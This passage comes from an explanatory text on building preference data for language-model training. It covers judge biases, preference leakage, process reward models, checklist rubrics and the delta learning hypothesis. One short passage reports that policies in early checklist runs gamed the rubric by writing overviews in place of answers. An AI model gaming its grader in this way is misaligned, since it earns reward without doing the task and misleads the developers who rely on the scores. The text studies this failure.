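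A difference in training may explain why reasoning judges did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments, while other experiments found that a critique before the verdict can do harm. Liu and colleagues trained their judges on the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b and found this essential. The weak judge in the other experiments had no such training.

On this evidence, benchmark accuracy is useful for ruling out bad judges. To choose among decent ones, a developer needs to do at least a small training run with the policy in question and grade the result with something other than the judge used in training.

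### Position and length

Some judges favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Song cites research in which models tended to pick the first option. A developer can measure this position bias by swapping the responses and counting how often the verdict changes. The usual remedy is to ask the judge to compare the responses in both orders.

Suppose two responses deserve marks of 7 and 6, but the judge adds 1.5 to whichever comes first. The marks are 8.5 and 6 in one order, and 7 and 7.5 in the other. Averaging them gives 7.75 and 6.75, which restores the correct one-mark gap. If the judge only names a winner, it picks each response once, and the result is a tie. Marking one response at a time avoids this bias.

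Length bias is harder to remove, because a longer answer is sometimes better. A developer can check for it by comparing how often the model and careful human judges pick the longer response on the same pairs. One remedy is to adjust scores for length, as AlpacaEval 2 does with its win rates.

Adjusting for length can go too far. In the bread example, A should beat B, which pads the same explanation out to three paragraphs. But A should also beat C, which is shorter because it leaves out why temperature matters. A length penalty strong enough to keep B from ever ranking above A could put C above A.

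### Favouring related models

Language models also tend to favour their own text and that of related models. They can even favour a model that learned from their text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Preference Leakage* using pairs of "student" models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered the same 30,000 prompts. One copy of Mistral 7B learned to imitate GPT-4o's answers, and another learned to imitate Gemini's. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the two students against each other.

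If $a$ is a student's win rate according to its own teacher and $b$ is its win rate according to the other teacher, the leakage score for two students is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_1-b_1}{a_1+b_1}+\frac{a_2-b_2}{a_2+b_2}\right)$$

If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. The actual score was 23.6%. It fell as the connection between judge and student became weaker:

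| Connection between judge and student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between other models' answers, for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to ordinary preference data. A judge's preferences seem to carry over much less when it chooses between responses than when it writes them. But a score of 5.2% is still a problem when researchers compare methods that differ by a point or two. For example, GPT-4 rated the original UltraFeedback responses and a GPT-4 model also grades AlpacaEval 2, so results on AlpacaEval 2 may make UltraFeedback look better than it is.

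The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time. To find out which differences affected the score, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses without changing their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini students, removing the style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. Rewriting answers in this way is also a useful test for formatting bias in general, although it may remove something of value, such as the numbered steps of a recipe.

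Li and colleagues tested several remedies on response pairs with human labels. They measured the bias as how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a response from one of its students, minus how often it wrongly preferred the other response. Without a remedy, the difference was 17.8 points. Warning the judge about the bias raised it slightly to 18.3, and rewriting the responses raised it to 18.7. Asking the judge to reason first lowered it to 15.6. The best method used a separate set of human-labelled examples to adjust the judge's scores, which lowered the difference to 7.3, though the judge still favoured its students.

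Song recommends a judge from a different model family. This should help, but different families can have the same preferences. The leakage score for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, which shows that the two judges agreed about each other's students. They could have agreed because both were right or because both favoured the same irrelevant features.

### Panels and search tools

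Another option is to combine the verdicts of several models. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from the same 10% of pairs, which all three misjudge, the majority is right only 87% of the time, and adding more such judges can't raise it above 90%. Song lists versions in which a senior model settles disagreements or the judges debate before voting, which may correct more of the errors that the judges don't share.

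Search tools can help judges correct errors of fact, such as the claim that mould makes bread go stale. In *Anyprefer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a web search tool and the score from a separate reward model, then asked it to rank five responses from Llama 2 7B. The best and worst responses became a preference pair. GPT-4o then checked the pair's quality, and if it was too low, the system revised its prompts and tried again.

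The trained model improved by an average of 18.55% on five text datasets. This figure covers the whole system, including the stronger judge, the quality check and repeated rounds of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the search tool. The quality check is also not fully independent, because the same model had already ranked the responses.

### Combining human and machine labels

Machine judgements are much cheaper than human ones, even when the judge reasons at length. Liu and colleagues ran their reasoning judges for about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, as many as they used to train the policy. If each of the 1,200 training steps covered 1,024 responses, the judges marked about 1.2 million responses, using about 11 seconds of GPU time on each. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, marking two responses costs about 1.2 cents, while PreferRead's participants earned about 30 cents for each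 comparison. Neither figure includes preparation, such as training the judges or writing instructions for the participants.

Because human labels cost so much more, it makes sense to use them where they help most. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders for 80% of pairs and is right about 90% of those. For the other 20%, its verdict changes with the order, so the developer has to choose at random. Overall accuracy is 82%. If people decide the uncertain pairs instead and get 80% of them right, accuracy rises to 88%, and the human labels cost an average of 6 cents per pair across all pairs. If people label a random 20% of pairs instead, accuracy stays at about 82%.

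People may do worse than this on the uncertain pairs, since pairs that confuse a model are often difficult for people too. Sending people only the uncertain pairs also misses the 8% of pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong, so developers should also have people check a random sample of the confident ones.

*Constitutional AI* used people to judge helpfulness and a model to judge harmlessness. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models from 2025, people verified a small set of preferences, which language models then used as guidance to curate a much larger set. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1 on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, the highest in their list and above several models with 70 billion parameters or more. A model of the same size and base from the first Skywork series scored 73.1. The larger, human-guided dataset may account for much of the 11-point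 gain. However, a better score on this benchmark does not guarantee a better policy after reinforcement learning.

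## What is judged: whole answers, single steps or separate criteria

The judge marked each of the four bread answers as a whole and for general quality, giving them 9, 7, 7 and 3. A developer can change either of these choices and keep the other.

| | One criterion | Several criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole answer** | One mark from 0 to 9 for overall quality | One mark for helpfulness, another for safety |
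| **Part of an answer** | A label of right or wrong for each step of a calculation | A mark for accuracy and another for relevance for each sentence |

Judging smaller pieces of an answer shows where it went wrong, while judging it on separate criteria shows in what way. The two are easy to confuse because both replace one score with several.

### One verdict on a whole solution

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines three kinds of training by the feedback that comes with each solution. In all three, the learner sees the text of every step. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the outcome of the whole solution, process supervision adds a label for every step, and partial supervision adds one every $k$ steps. Judging whether a step is right may take an expert or a formal proof checker.

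The longer a solution is, the harder it is to judge any one step by whether the final answer is right. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the answer. A wrong third step then never leads to the right answer. A correct third step does so 63% of the time in a ten-step solution, since the other nine steps must also be right, but only 8% of the time in a fifty-step solution. It therefore takes many more samples to tell a correct step from a wrong one in the longer solution.

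### Labels for single steps

Lightman et al. (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels for single solution steps. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole solution. Process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision on MATH, and their best model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems.

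Labels like these are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labeller with sampling. Starting from the end of a step, a language model called the completer writes several continuations, each running to a final answer. A program compares those answers with the known correct one. The label for step $t$ is

$$c_t = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all continuations from step } t}$$

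If 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 0.75. Its hard label is 1, because a hard label only records whether at least one continuation succeeded. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels for convenience and found little difference between the two kinds of label.

They then used reinforcement learning to compare rewards for each step with a single reward for the whole solution. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

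| Model and test | Before | Whole-solution rewards | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards did better every time, but whole-solution rewards had already produced 61% to 67% of the gain. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, step rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on the harder MATH problems. Song's principle that outcome-level judgements are insufficient for complex reasoning is too strong given these results.

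*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* also found that results depend heavily on how the step scores are combined into one number. Suppose a ten-step solution scores 0.95 on every step, and a three-step solution scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70. Taking the lowest score favours the long solution, 0.95 to 0.70. Multiplying the scores favours the short one, 0.69 to 0.60, because every extra step scored below 1 lowers the product. Adding the scores would reward padding, because every extra step would raise the total.

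Sampling costs less than hiring experts but still takes a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations from every step of a 16-step solution requires 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search for the first wrong step. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half; if none does, it moves to the first half. Four rounds, or 32 continuations, are enough for 16 steps. But if the completer recovers from an early mistake, the search moves to the wrong half.

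### When a step label misleads

A label of 0.75 measures how often this completer succeeds from this point, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes errors in both directions. A wrong step may get a high label because a strong completer repairs it, and a correct step may get a low label because the completer fails later.

Suppose a completer succeeds 10% of the time from a certain wrong step, and also 10% of the time from a correct step in a very hard problem. With eight continuations from each step, the wrong step has a 57% chance of getting a hard label of 1, because at least one continuation succeeds. The correct step has a 43% chance of getting a hard label of 0, because none do. Soft labels average 0.1 for both steps, so they can't be used to distinguish the two either.

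Using more continuations makes a wrong step more likely to be labelled correct. Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels from their largest completer were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more.

Even an accurate label of 0.75 may be a poor measure of the step itself. If the previous step was also labelled 0.75, the new step may have contributed nothing, since a sentence that only restated the problem would get the same label.

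Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of step labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions by sampling and with Qwen2.5-72B as a judge, and used PRM800K for human labels. They then tested the resulting reward models in two ways. In ProcessBench, the model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Performance is measured by an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. In the other test, the reward model chose one of eight solutions to each problem and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct.

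| Source of step labels | ProcessBench, average | Its easiest part (GSM8K) | Its Omni-MATH part | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Language model judge | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| People | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

Sampled labels were best on easy school problems, where a completer can usually finish a sound solution, but far behind on Omni-MATH. Human labels did best overall with less than a third as much data. However, they were applied to a different set of solutions, so only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of the labels.

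The order reverses in the last column. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model writing the solutions often reached right answers through flawed steps. Overlooking those flaws does not lower a reward model's score when only the answer counts. The differences in that column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, higher than all three.

A developer who only wants right answers may therefore find sampled labels good enough. For finding errors in reasoning, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping only solutions where sampling and the judge agree on where the error is. This kept about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In a larger set filtered the same way, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones. The two had been about equal before filtering, probably because noise had hidden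 the difference.

### Sentences and facts

An explanation of why bread goes stale has no final answer for a program to check, so sampling continuations can't be used to judge its steps. Song lists methods that judge sentences or facts instead. Fine-Grained RLHF, from 2023, gives sentences separate rewards for different qualities. ACPO splits a response into single factual claims and scores each by how consistently the model itself supports it.

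Judging each sentence separately allows training to penalise one invented sentence in an otherwise good answer. If the whole answer gets a single low mark, training lowers the probability of the true sentences along with the false one. However, checking a claim against the model's own consistency misses errors that the model makes every time, such as always giving mould as the reason bread goes stale.

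Judging facts one at a time also misses what an answer leaves out. Every sentence in response C is true, but the response doesn't explain why temperature matters. Trivial claims can also inflate the share of claims that are true. An answer with three true claims and one false one is 75% accurate, and adding eight true but trivial claims raises that to 92%. The whole answer therefore also needs to be judged for completeness and relevance.

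### Several criteria and one decision

The two responses that tied earlier with an average of 6 were P, which scored 9 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and Q, which scored 6 for both. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, P scores 6.6 and Q scores 6, so P is preferred.

If the developer then trains on P as the chosen response, training reinforces all of P, including whatever earned it a 3 for safety. The total of 6.6 doesn't show the low safety score, and someone who has only the totals can't reweight the criteria later.

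Some preferences do not match any choice of weights. Suppose response R scores 7 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, the totals are $3+6w$ for P, 6 for Q and $4+3w$ for R. R beats Q only if $w$ is above two thirds, and beats P only if $w$ is below one third, so R never comes first. A different rule, such as choosing the most helpful response that scores at least 4 for safety, would select R.

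Giving criteria equal weight may not give them equal influence. If helpfulness scores range only from 6 to 7 and safety scores from 2 to 9, differences in safety will determine most comparisons.

Keeping the criteria apart does not avoid the problem, because the policy still has to give P and Q some probability. Suppose a developer trains a policy with DPO on both verdicts, with P chosen over Q for helpfulness and Q chosen over P for safety. The two pairs push the policy equally in opposite directions, so it learns nothing about which response to prefer, which is the same tie that equal weights produce.

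A developer can postpone choosing which quality to emphasise, but somebody still has to choose when the model is in use. Song describes SteerLM, in which the model's input specifies the emphasis, and other methods that train separate models and merge their parameters.

### Checklists written for each prompt

UltraFeedback used the same four criteria for every prompt. A rubric can instead list what matters for one particular prompt. For the bread question, the criteria might be whether the answer explains the effect of temperature (weight 100), whether its claims are true (100) and whether it avoids padding (50). Suppose B gets marks of 95, 100 and 30 out of 100, and C gets 20, 100 and 95. Their weighted averages are 84 and 67, although both got 7 when each answer was given a single mark.

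*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested checklists on 130,000 instructions from real conversations. Four small Qwen models first answered each instruction, with varying success. Qwen2.5-72B used these answers to list the ways a response could fail, then turned the list into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model later judged new responses one question at a time, giving 25 scores from 0 to 100 for each question, which the researchers averaged.

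Language models are poor at checking details such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, so the 72B model wrote a program for each question that a program could answer exactly. The researchers averaged the program's result with the judge's score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each instruction. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained the same 7B model on them with DPO.

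For comparison, the researchers had the same judge give 25 scores for overall quality, using a nearly identical prompt without the checklist. They also tried UltraFeedback's four criteria and the Skywork reward model. IFEval and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two benchmarks test general helpfulness.

| Source of judgements | IFEval | InFoBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
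|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 36.2 | 42.8 |
| Judge, one overall mark | 73.0 | 76.1 | 33.4 | 44.4 |
| Judge, four fixed criteria | 71.5 | 80.0 | 38.7 | 47.9 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 41.5 | 50.3 |
| Checklists and programs | 77.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 | 48.4 |

(The IFEval scores are for whole prompts under lenient marking. The AlpacaEval scores correct for length, and the Arena-Hard scores for style.)

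Checklists beat the single overall mark on all four, by between 3.7 and 8.0 points. Both methods used the same judge, so this is good evidence that the way of asking matters. The advantage is largest on InFoBench, which closely resembles the training signal because it measures the share of requirements a response meets. Skywork did better than checklists on the two general benchmarks. Under strict marking, checklist training barely changed the model's IFEval score, from 72.5 to 72.6.

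The comparison also changes several things at once, because the checklist version adds weights and programs. Another test, on FollowBench, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints, suggests that the programs weren't the whole reason for the difference. The starting model met every constraint 71.4% of the time, and training raised this to 73.8% without programs, 73.6% with programs alone and 75.3% with both.

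An example from the paper shows why both help. Of two responses to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one was correct and the other was a jumble of several languages. The checking program and the judge without a checklist each gave both responses 100. With the checklist, the judge gave the correct response 95 and the jumbled one 0. A program gives exact results for what it tests, but it may not test for the error in a response.

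Models can also game a checklist. In early runs, some learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a question to every list about whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. The method is also weak on safety. Checklist scores were higher for the better response in 71.4% of RewardBench's safety comparisons, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Marking is slow as well. It took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, although using five marks per question instead of 25 would cut the time by more than half and keep most of the benefit.

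### Why detailed questions helped here and hurt in AIR

In AIR, detailed questions for each prompt produced a worse model than general guidelines did. The two methods differ in almost every detail, although they sound alike.

| | He and colleagues | *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the questions | Llama 3.1 8B, from the prompt alone | Qwen2.5 72B, after seeing answers of varying quality |
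| Material in front of the judge | Two responses and four to seven questions | One response and one question |
| Judge's output | Answers to all the questions, then a mark from 0 to 9 for each response | An average of 25 marks from 0 to 100 |
| Combining the answers | Left to the judge | A fixed weighted average |

He and colleagues told their judge to base its mark on how many checklist questions it had answered "yes", and the marks did rise with the share of yeses. If answers A and B both explain the effect of temperature, both get a yes, and B's padding doesn't affect the count unless a question covers it. This fits their suggestion that a detailed checklist narrows what the judge considers.

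The checklist researchers tested one of these differences by having the 72B model write questions from the prompt alone. Training with these questions lowered the model's average IFEval score from 77.3 to 76.9, while training with questions based on sample answers raised it to 78.6. On InFoBench, the two kinds of list did equally well.

The most likely remaining cause is the overload that He and colleagues suspected, since their judge had to answer every question about two responses before giving its marks. Trying each team's questions in the other's format would settle the matter, but neither team did so. AIR's loss was also only 0.9 points.

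### Judging a sequence of actions

An agent that researches a question on the web produces a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning, searches, page visits and results that ends in an answer. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs from such trajectories. Their questions required lengthy research, taking a strong agent 11.2 tool calls on average.

An 8-billion-parameter agent, already trained on successful examples, attempted each task several times. A language model judge then scored each attempt as a whole on several criteria, including logical consistency and factual correctness. The researchers paired each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst and dropped pairs with equal scores, which left about 21,000 pairs.

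DPO on these pairs improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on GAIA, from 47.6% to 51.5%. Those percentages fit a test of 103 questions, in which case the agent answered four more correctly. Gains on all six benchmarks are still encouraging, and they show that judging whole trajectories can work. But Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with judging single actions, so it is unclear which works better.

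Judging an agent's whole run has advantages over judging single steps. A judge who sees only one step might mark down a search that found nothing, even though it may have been sensible to try. A judge also needs to see many steps to tell whether the agent gathered enough evidence or noticed that two sources disagreed.

A drawback of judging whole trajectories is that the verdict applies equally to every action. Suppose the chosen trajectory includes a pointless repeated search, and the rejected one has ten sensible actions and one misread page. DPO favours the pointless search and penalises the ten sensible actions. Training on many pairs corrects some of this, because DPO rewards actions that are more common in chosen trajectories than in rejected ones. But an action that appears equally often in both is not rewarded, even if success depends on it.

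A developer can narrow down which actions made one attempt better than another by starting both from the same point. If the attempts share their first six actions, those actions add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel out of the DPO loss, so only the later actions affect training.

Sampling continuations from every action, as in Math-Shepherd, would give finer labels but require many more tool calls. For a trajectory with 11 tool calls, eight continuations from each would take about 440 further calls if each continuation used the calls that remained. At the search price that Zhou and colleagues assume, $1 per thousand calls, the extra calls for 10,000 trajectories would cost about $4,400. The web may also change between continuations, so a difference in outcome may not come from the action. Labelling at intervals would cost less but give coarser labels. If a judge checks a 12-step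 trajectory after every fourth step, a failure can be traced to a block of four actions, but not to the one that caused it.

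## Ranking responses by their source instead of by a judge

A developer can label a preference pair without judging either response. A stronger model writes one response, a weaker model writes the other, and the stronger model's response counts as chosen. For the bread question, two models from the same family, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, could each write an answer, and the larger model's answer would count as chosen whatever the two answers contained.

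This saves the cost of a judge, which was about $10,000 for using GPT-4o on Tülu 3's preference data. It also mislabels some pairs, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that labels based on model size matched GPT-4o's preferences in 80.5% of pairs from two Qwen 2.5 models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared such labels with known answers and found them right for 84% to 89% of pairs on agent tasks and about 66% on reasoning problems. But these figures cover only the roughly one-fifth of pairs that the known answers could rank, because both responses were wrong in most pairs.

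### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between two responses the delta, and argue that it can teach a model even when both responses are weak. Their hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with the chosen response better than the rejected one, for which two things hold:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so imitating it does harm or at best no good.
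2. Preference training on the pair still improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen response.

The claim is only that such pairs exist, so a pair that fails to help doesn't refute it. Developers need to know how often the method works.

A first test used UltraFeedback without the responses from models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. Training it to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised it to 64.5.

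A second experiment replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response.

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The model had learned to prefer more bold sections rather than to write three of them, and in one example it put nearly every word in bold. This strongly supports the hypothesis, but it is also a reason for caution, because DPO amplified a consistent difference between the responses far beyond anything in the data. It would presumably do the same with a difference the developer hadn't noticed.

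The third experiment used ordinary differences in quality. Llama 3.1 8B trained on 50,000 pairs in which its own response was chosen over one from Llama 3.2 3B. Its average across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. The gain is small, but the model improved without any chosen response being better than its own. Training it to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and training it on the pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

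### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a classifier that answers yes or no. Each classifier is a direction, $\theta$, in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. Training a student to prefer the stronger teacher's answers moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions:

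$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. Their angles to the truth are 36, 54 and 72 degrees, with cosines 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The difference $v$ therefore has a component of $0.59-0.31=0.28$ towards the truth, even though fully imitating either teacher would make the student worse. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, these errors are unlikely to align with the student's own, so a short step along $v$ usually helps. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies improve the student.

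However, the improvement can be tiny. If all three classifiers' errors point in unrelated directions, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% and then gets worse with further training. The proof shows why the direction can be right, but it doesn't explain gains of several points in language models. It also assumes the teachers' errors are random, which may not be true of two models with different writing styles.

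### The comparison with Tülu 3

The largest test started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. The original preference data contained responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced every response with one from a small model. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, generation took about 6% of the original computation. The evaluation scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

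| Data for DPO | Average |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original data | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data. Its 0.4-point lead means little, because the researchers picked the best of five random seeds for that run, as the Tülu 3 team had done for its own model.

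Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, slightly above the student, and scored 63.1 on MATH against the student's 31.2, so it was not really a weak teacher. The pair that preferred the 1.5B model's responses over the 0.5B model's is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the student gained 2.1 points even though the 1.5B model averaged only 45.8.

They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o rated samples of the responses from 1 to 5, which gave the average gap in quality between the models in each pairing. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Two pairings, in which the 72B model's responses were chosen over the 32B's or the 14B's, left the student worse than before. In both, the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. The researchers suspect that DPO suppresses good behaviour when both responses are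 much better than the student's own.

### Which differences in reasoning matter

The quality gap between two models is an average, and individual pairs of responses can vary enormously. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined individual pairs, using mathematics problems and Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason at length. DPO with s1-7B's responses preferred over s1-3B's, without checking the answers, worked about as well as DPO with correct solutions preferred over incorrect ones, both from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

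They next kept s1-3B as the rejected model and used stronger and stronger chosen models, up to Nemotron-49B. Results in mathematics barely changed, but those in science and coding improved steadily. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, marked the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- factuality (using the numbers and conditions in the problem)
- strategy coherence (having a suitable plan)
- step coherence (each step following from the one before)
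- computational precision
- signal-to-noise (little padding or repetition)

The gap widened on all five, and for step coherence it grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap for the gains outside mathematics. But the same model wrote the rejected responses throughout, so the gap widened only when the chosen responses improved, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

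Whether the chosen answer was right mattered less than one might expect. They tried every combination of right and wrong for the chosen and rejected answers, using Nemotron-4B's solutions to the same 3,500 problems. Training on right answers chosen over wrong ones raised the student's mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%, and even training on wrong answers chosen over right ones raised it. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning.

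That doesn't explain the reversed pairs very well, since the wrong solutions would have to be better reasoned than the right ones. Part of the reason may be that the researchers kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run, which could lift every result a little above the starting score.

Finally, they started with 16,500 pairs that preferred a response from s1-32B to one from s1-3B, and selected those with the largest gaps. Training on the top 1,000 raised accuracy by up to 2 points on easier mathematics problems and 2.3 points on harder ones. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder problems was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. Step coherence was the most consistent basis for selection, although 87% of its top 1,000 pairs were also in the top 1,000 for strategy coherence.

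A small number of pairs was therefore enough, but the comparison didn't include random subsets of the same size, so it's unclear how much the selection contributed. The selection also requires a judge again. Rating 33,000 responses five times each takes 165,000 ratings, which cancels much of the work saved by ranking responses by source.

### When style predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) object in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that two models differ in more than quality. When every pair of responses comes from the same two models, knowing which model wrote a response is enough to tell whether it won, as in the AIR run that failed.

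Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%. Someone who knows only which responses have bullet points could guess that the response with them is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both or neither have them. Only the chosen response has them in $0.8\times0.7$, or 56%, of pairs, and only the rejected one in $0.2\times0.3$, or 6%. A coin toss is right for half of the other 38%, so the guesses are right 75% of the time.

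For any rates $p_c$ and $p_r$, the same sum gives

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\bigl[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\bigr] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

If the rejected model uses the feature more, the guesser can bet the other way, so in general the accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

The formula also applies to features the developer wants. If the chosen model answers correctly 70% of the time and the rejected model 55%, correctness predicts the label only 57.5% of the time. Bullet points would predict it much better, and DPO has no way to identify which of the two features the developer meant to teach.

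More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the rates stay the same. An overall gap of zero isn't enough either, because gaps on different kinds of prompts can cancel out. If the chosen model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in coding, the policy can still learn each gap separately, since its output depends on the prompt.

When many models generate the responses, one that uses a lot of bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others. If it does each equally often, the average difference in bullet points between chosen and rejected responses is zero, and guessing which response was chosen from its bullet points is right only half the time. A difference remains if better models generally use more bullet points, or if bullet points make the judge more likely to choose a response.

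### One pair of models against many

Curci and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1B-SFT. The responses in its original preference data came from many models, and a language model judged them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced all the responses with text from a single pair of models, trying five pairs in turn. The table gives the average change in points over four benchmarks, from a starting score of 38.75.

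| Data for DPO | Change |
|---|---|
| Original data, many models and a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Average of the five pairs | −0.14 |

They also trained six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The original data improved all six. Pairs that ranked Qwen3 4B's responses above Qwen3 0.6B's improved three and made the other three worse.

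During training, the policies learned to tell chosen from rejected responses about 27% more accurately with single pairs, but they gained less on the benchmarks. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier that saw only 11 style features, such as bold text and numbered lists, separated chosen from rejected responses well for one OLMo 2 pair and perfectly for another pair of models.

This fits a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because replacing the responses also changed the real gap in quality, and a larger gap would also make the two sides easier to tell apart. Length doesn't fit this explanation well. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time, yet those pairs gave the best results. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in typical length and gave poor results. The training loss corrected for length, which may have weakened that shortcut. Curci and colleagues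 did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, which they considered impractical for such varied data.

One study tested whether generating responses with more models would help without a judge. The researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores. For each prompt, they drew models from two different tiers and marked the response from the higher tier as chosen.

| Model trained | Average single pair | Nine generators, no judge | Original data |
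|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models did better with nine generators, but most of the shortfall remained. The gains came largely from IFEval, which tests instruction following. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on GSM8K.

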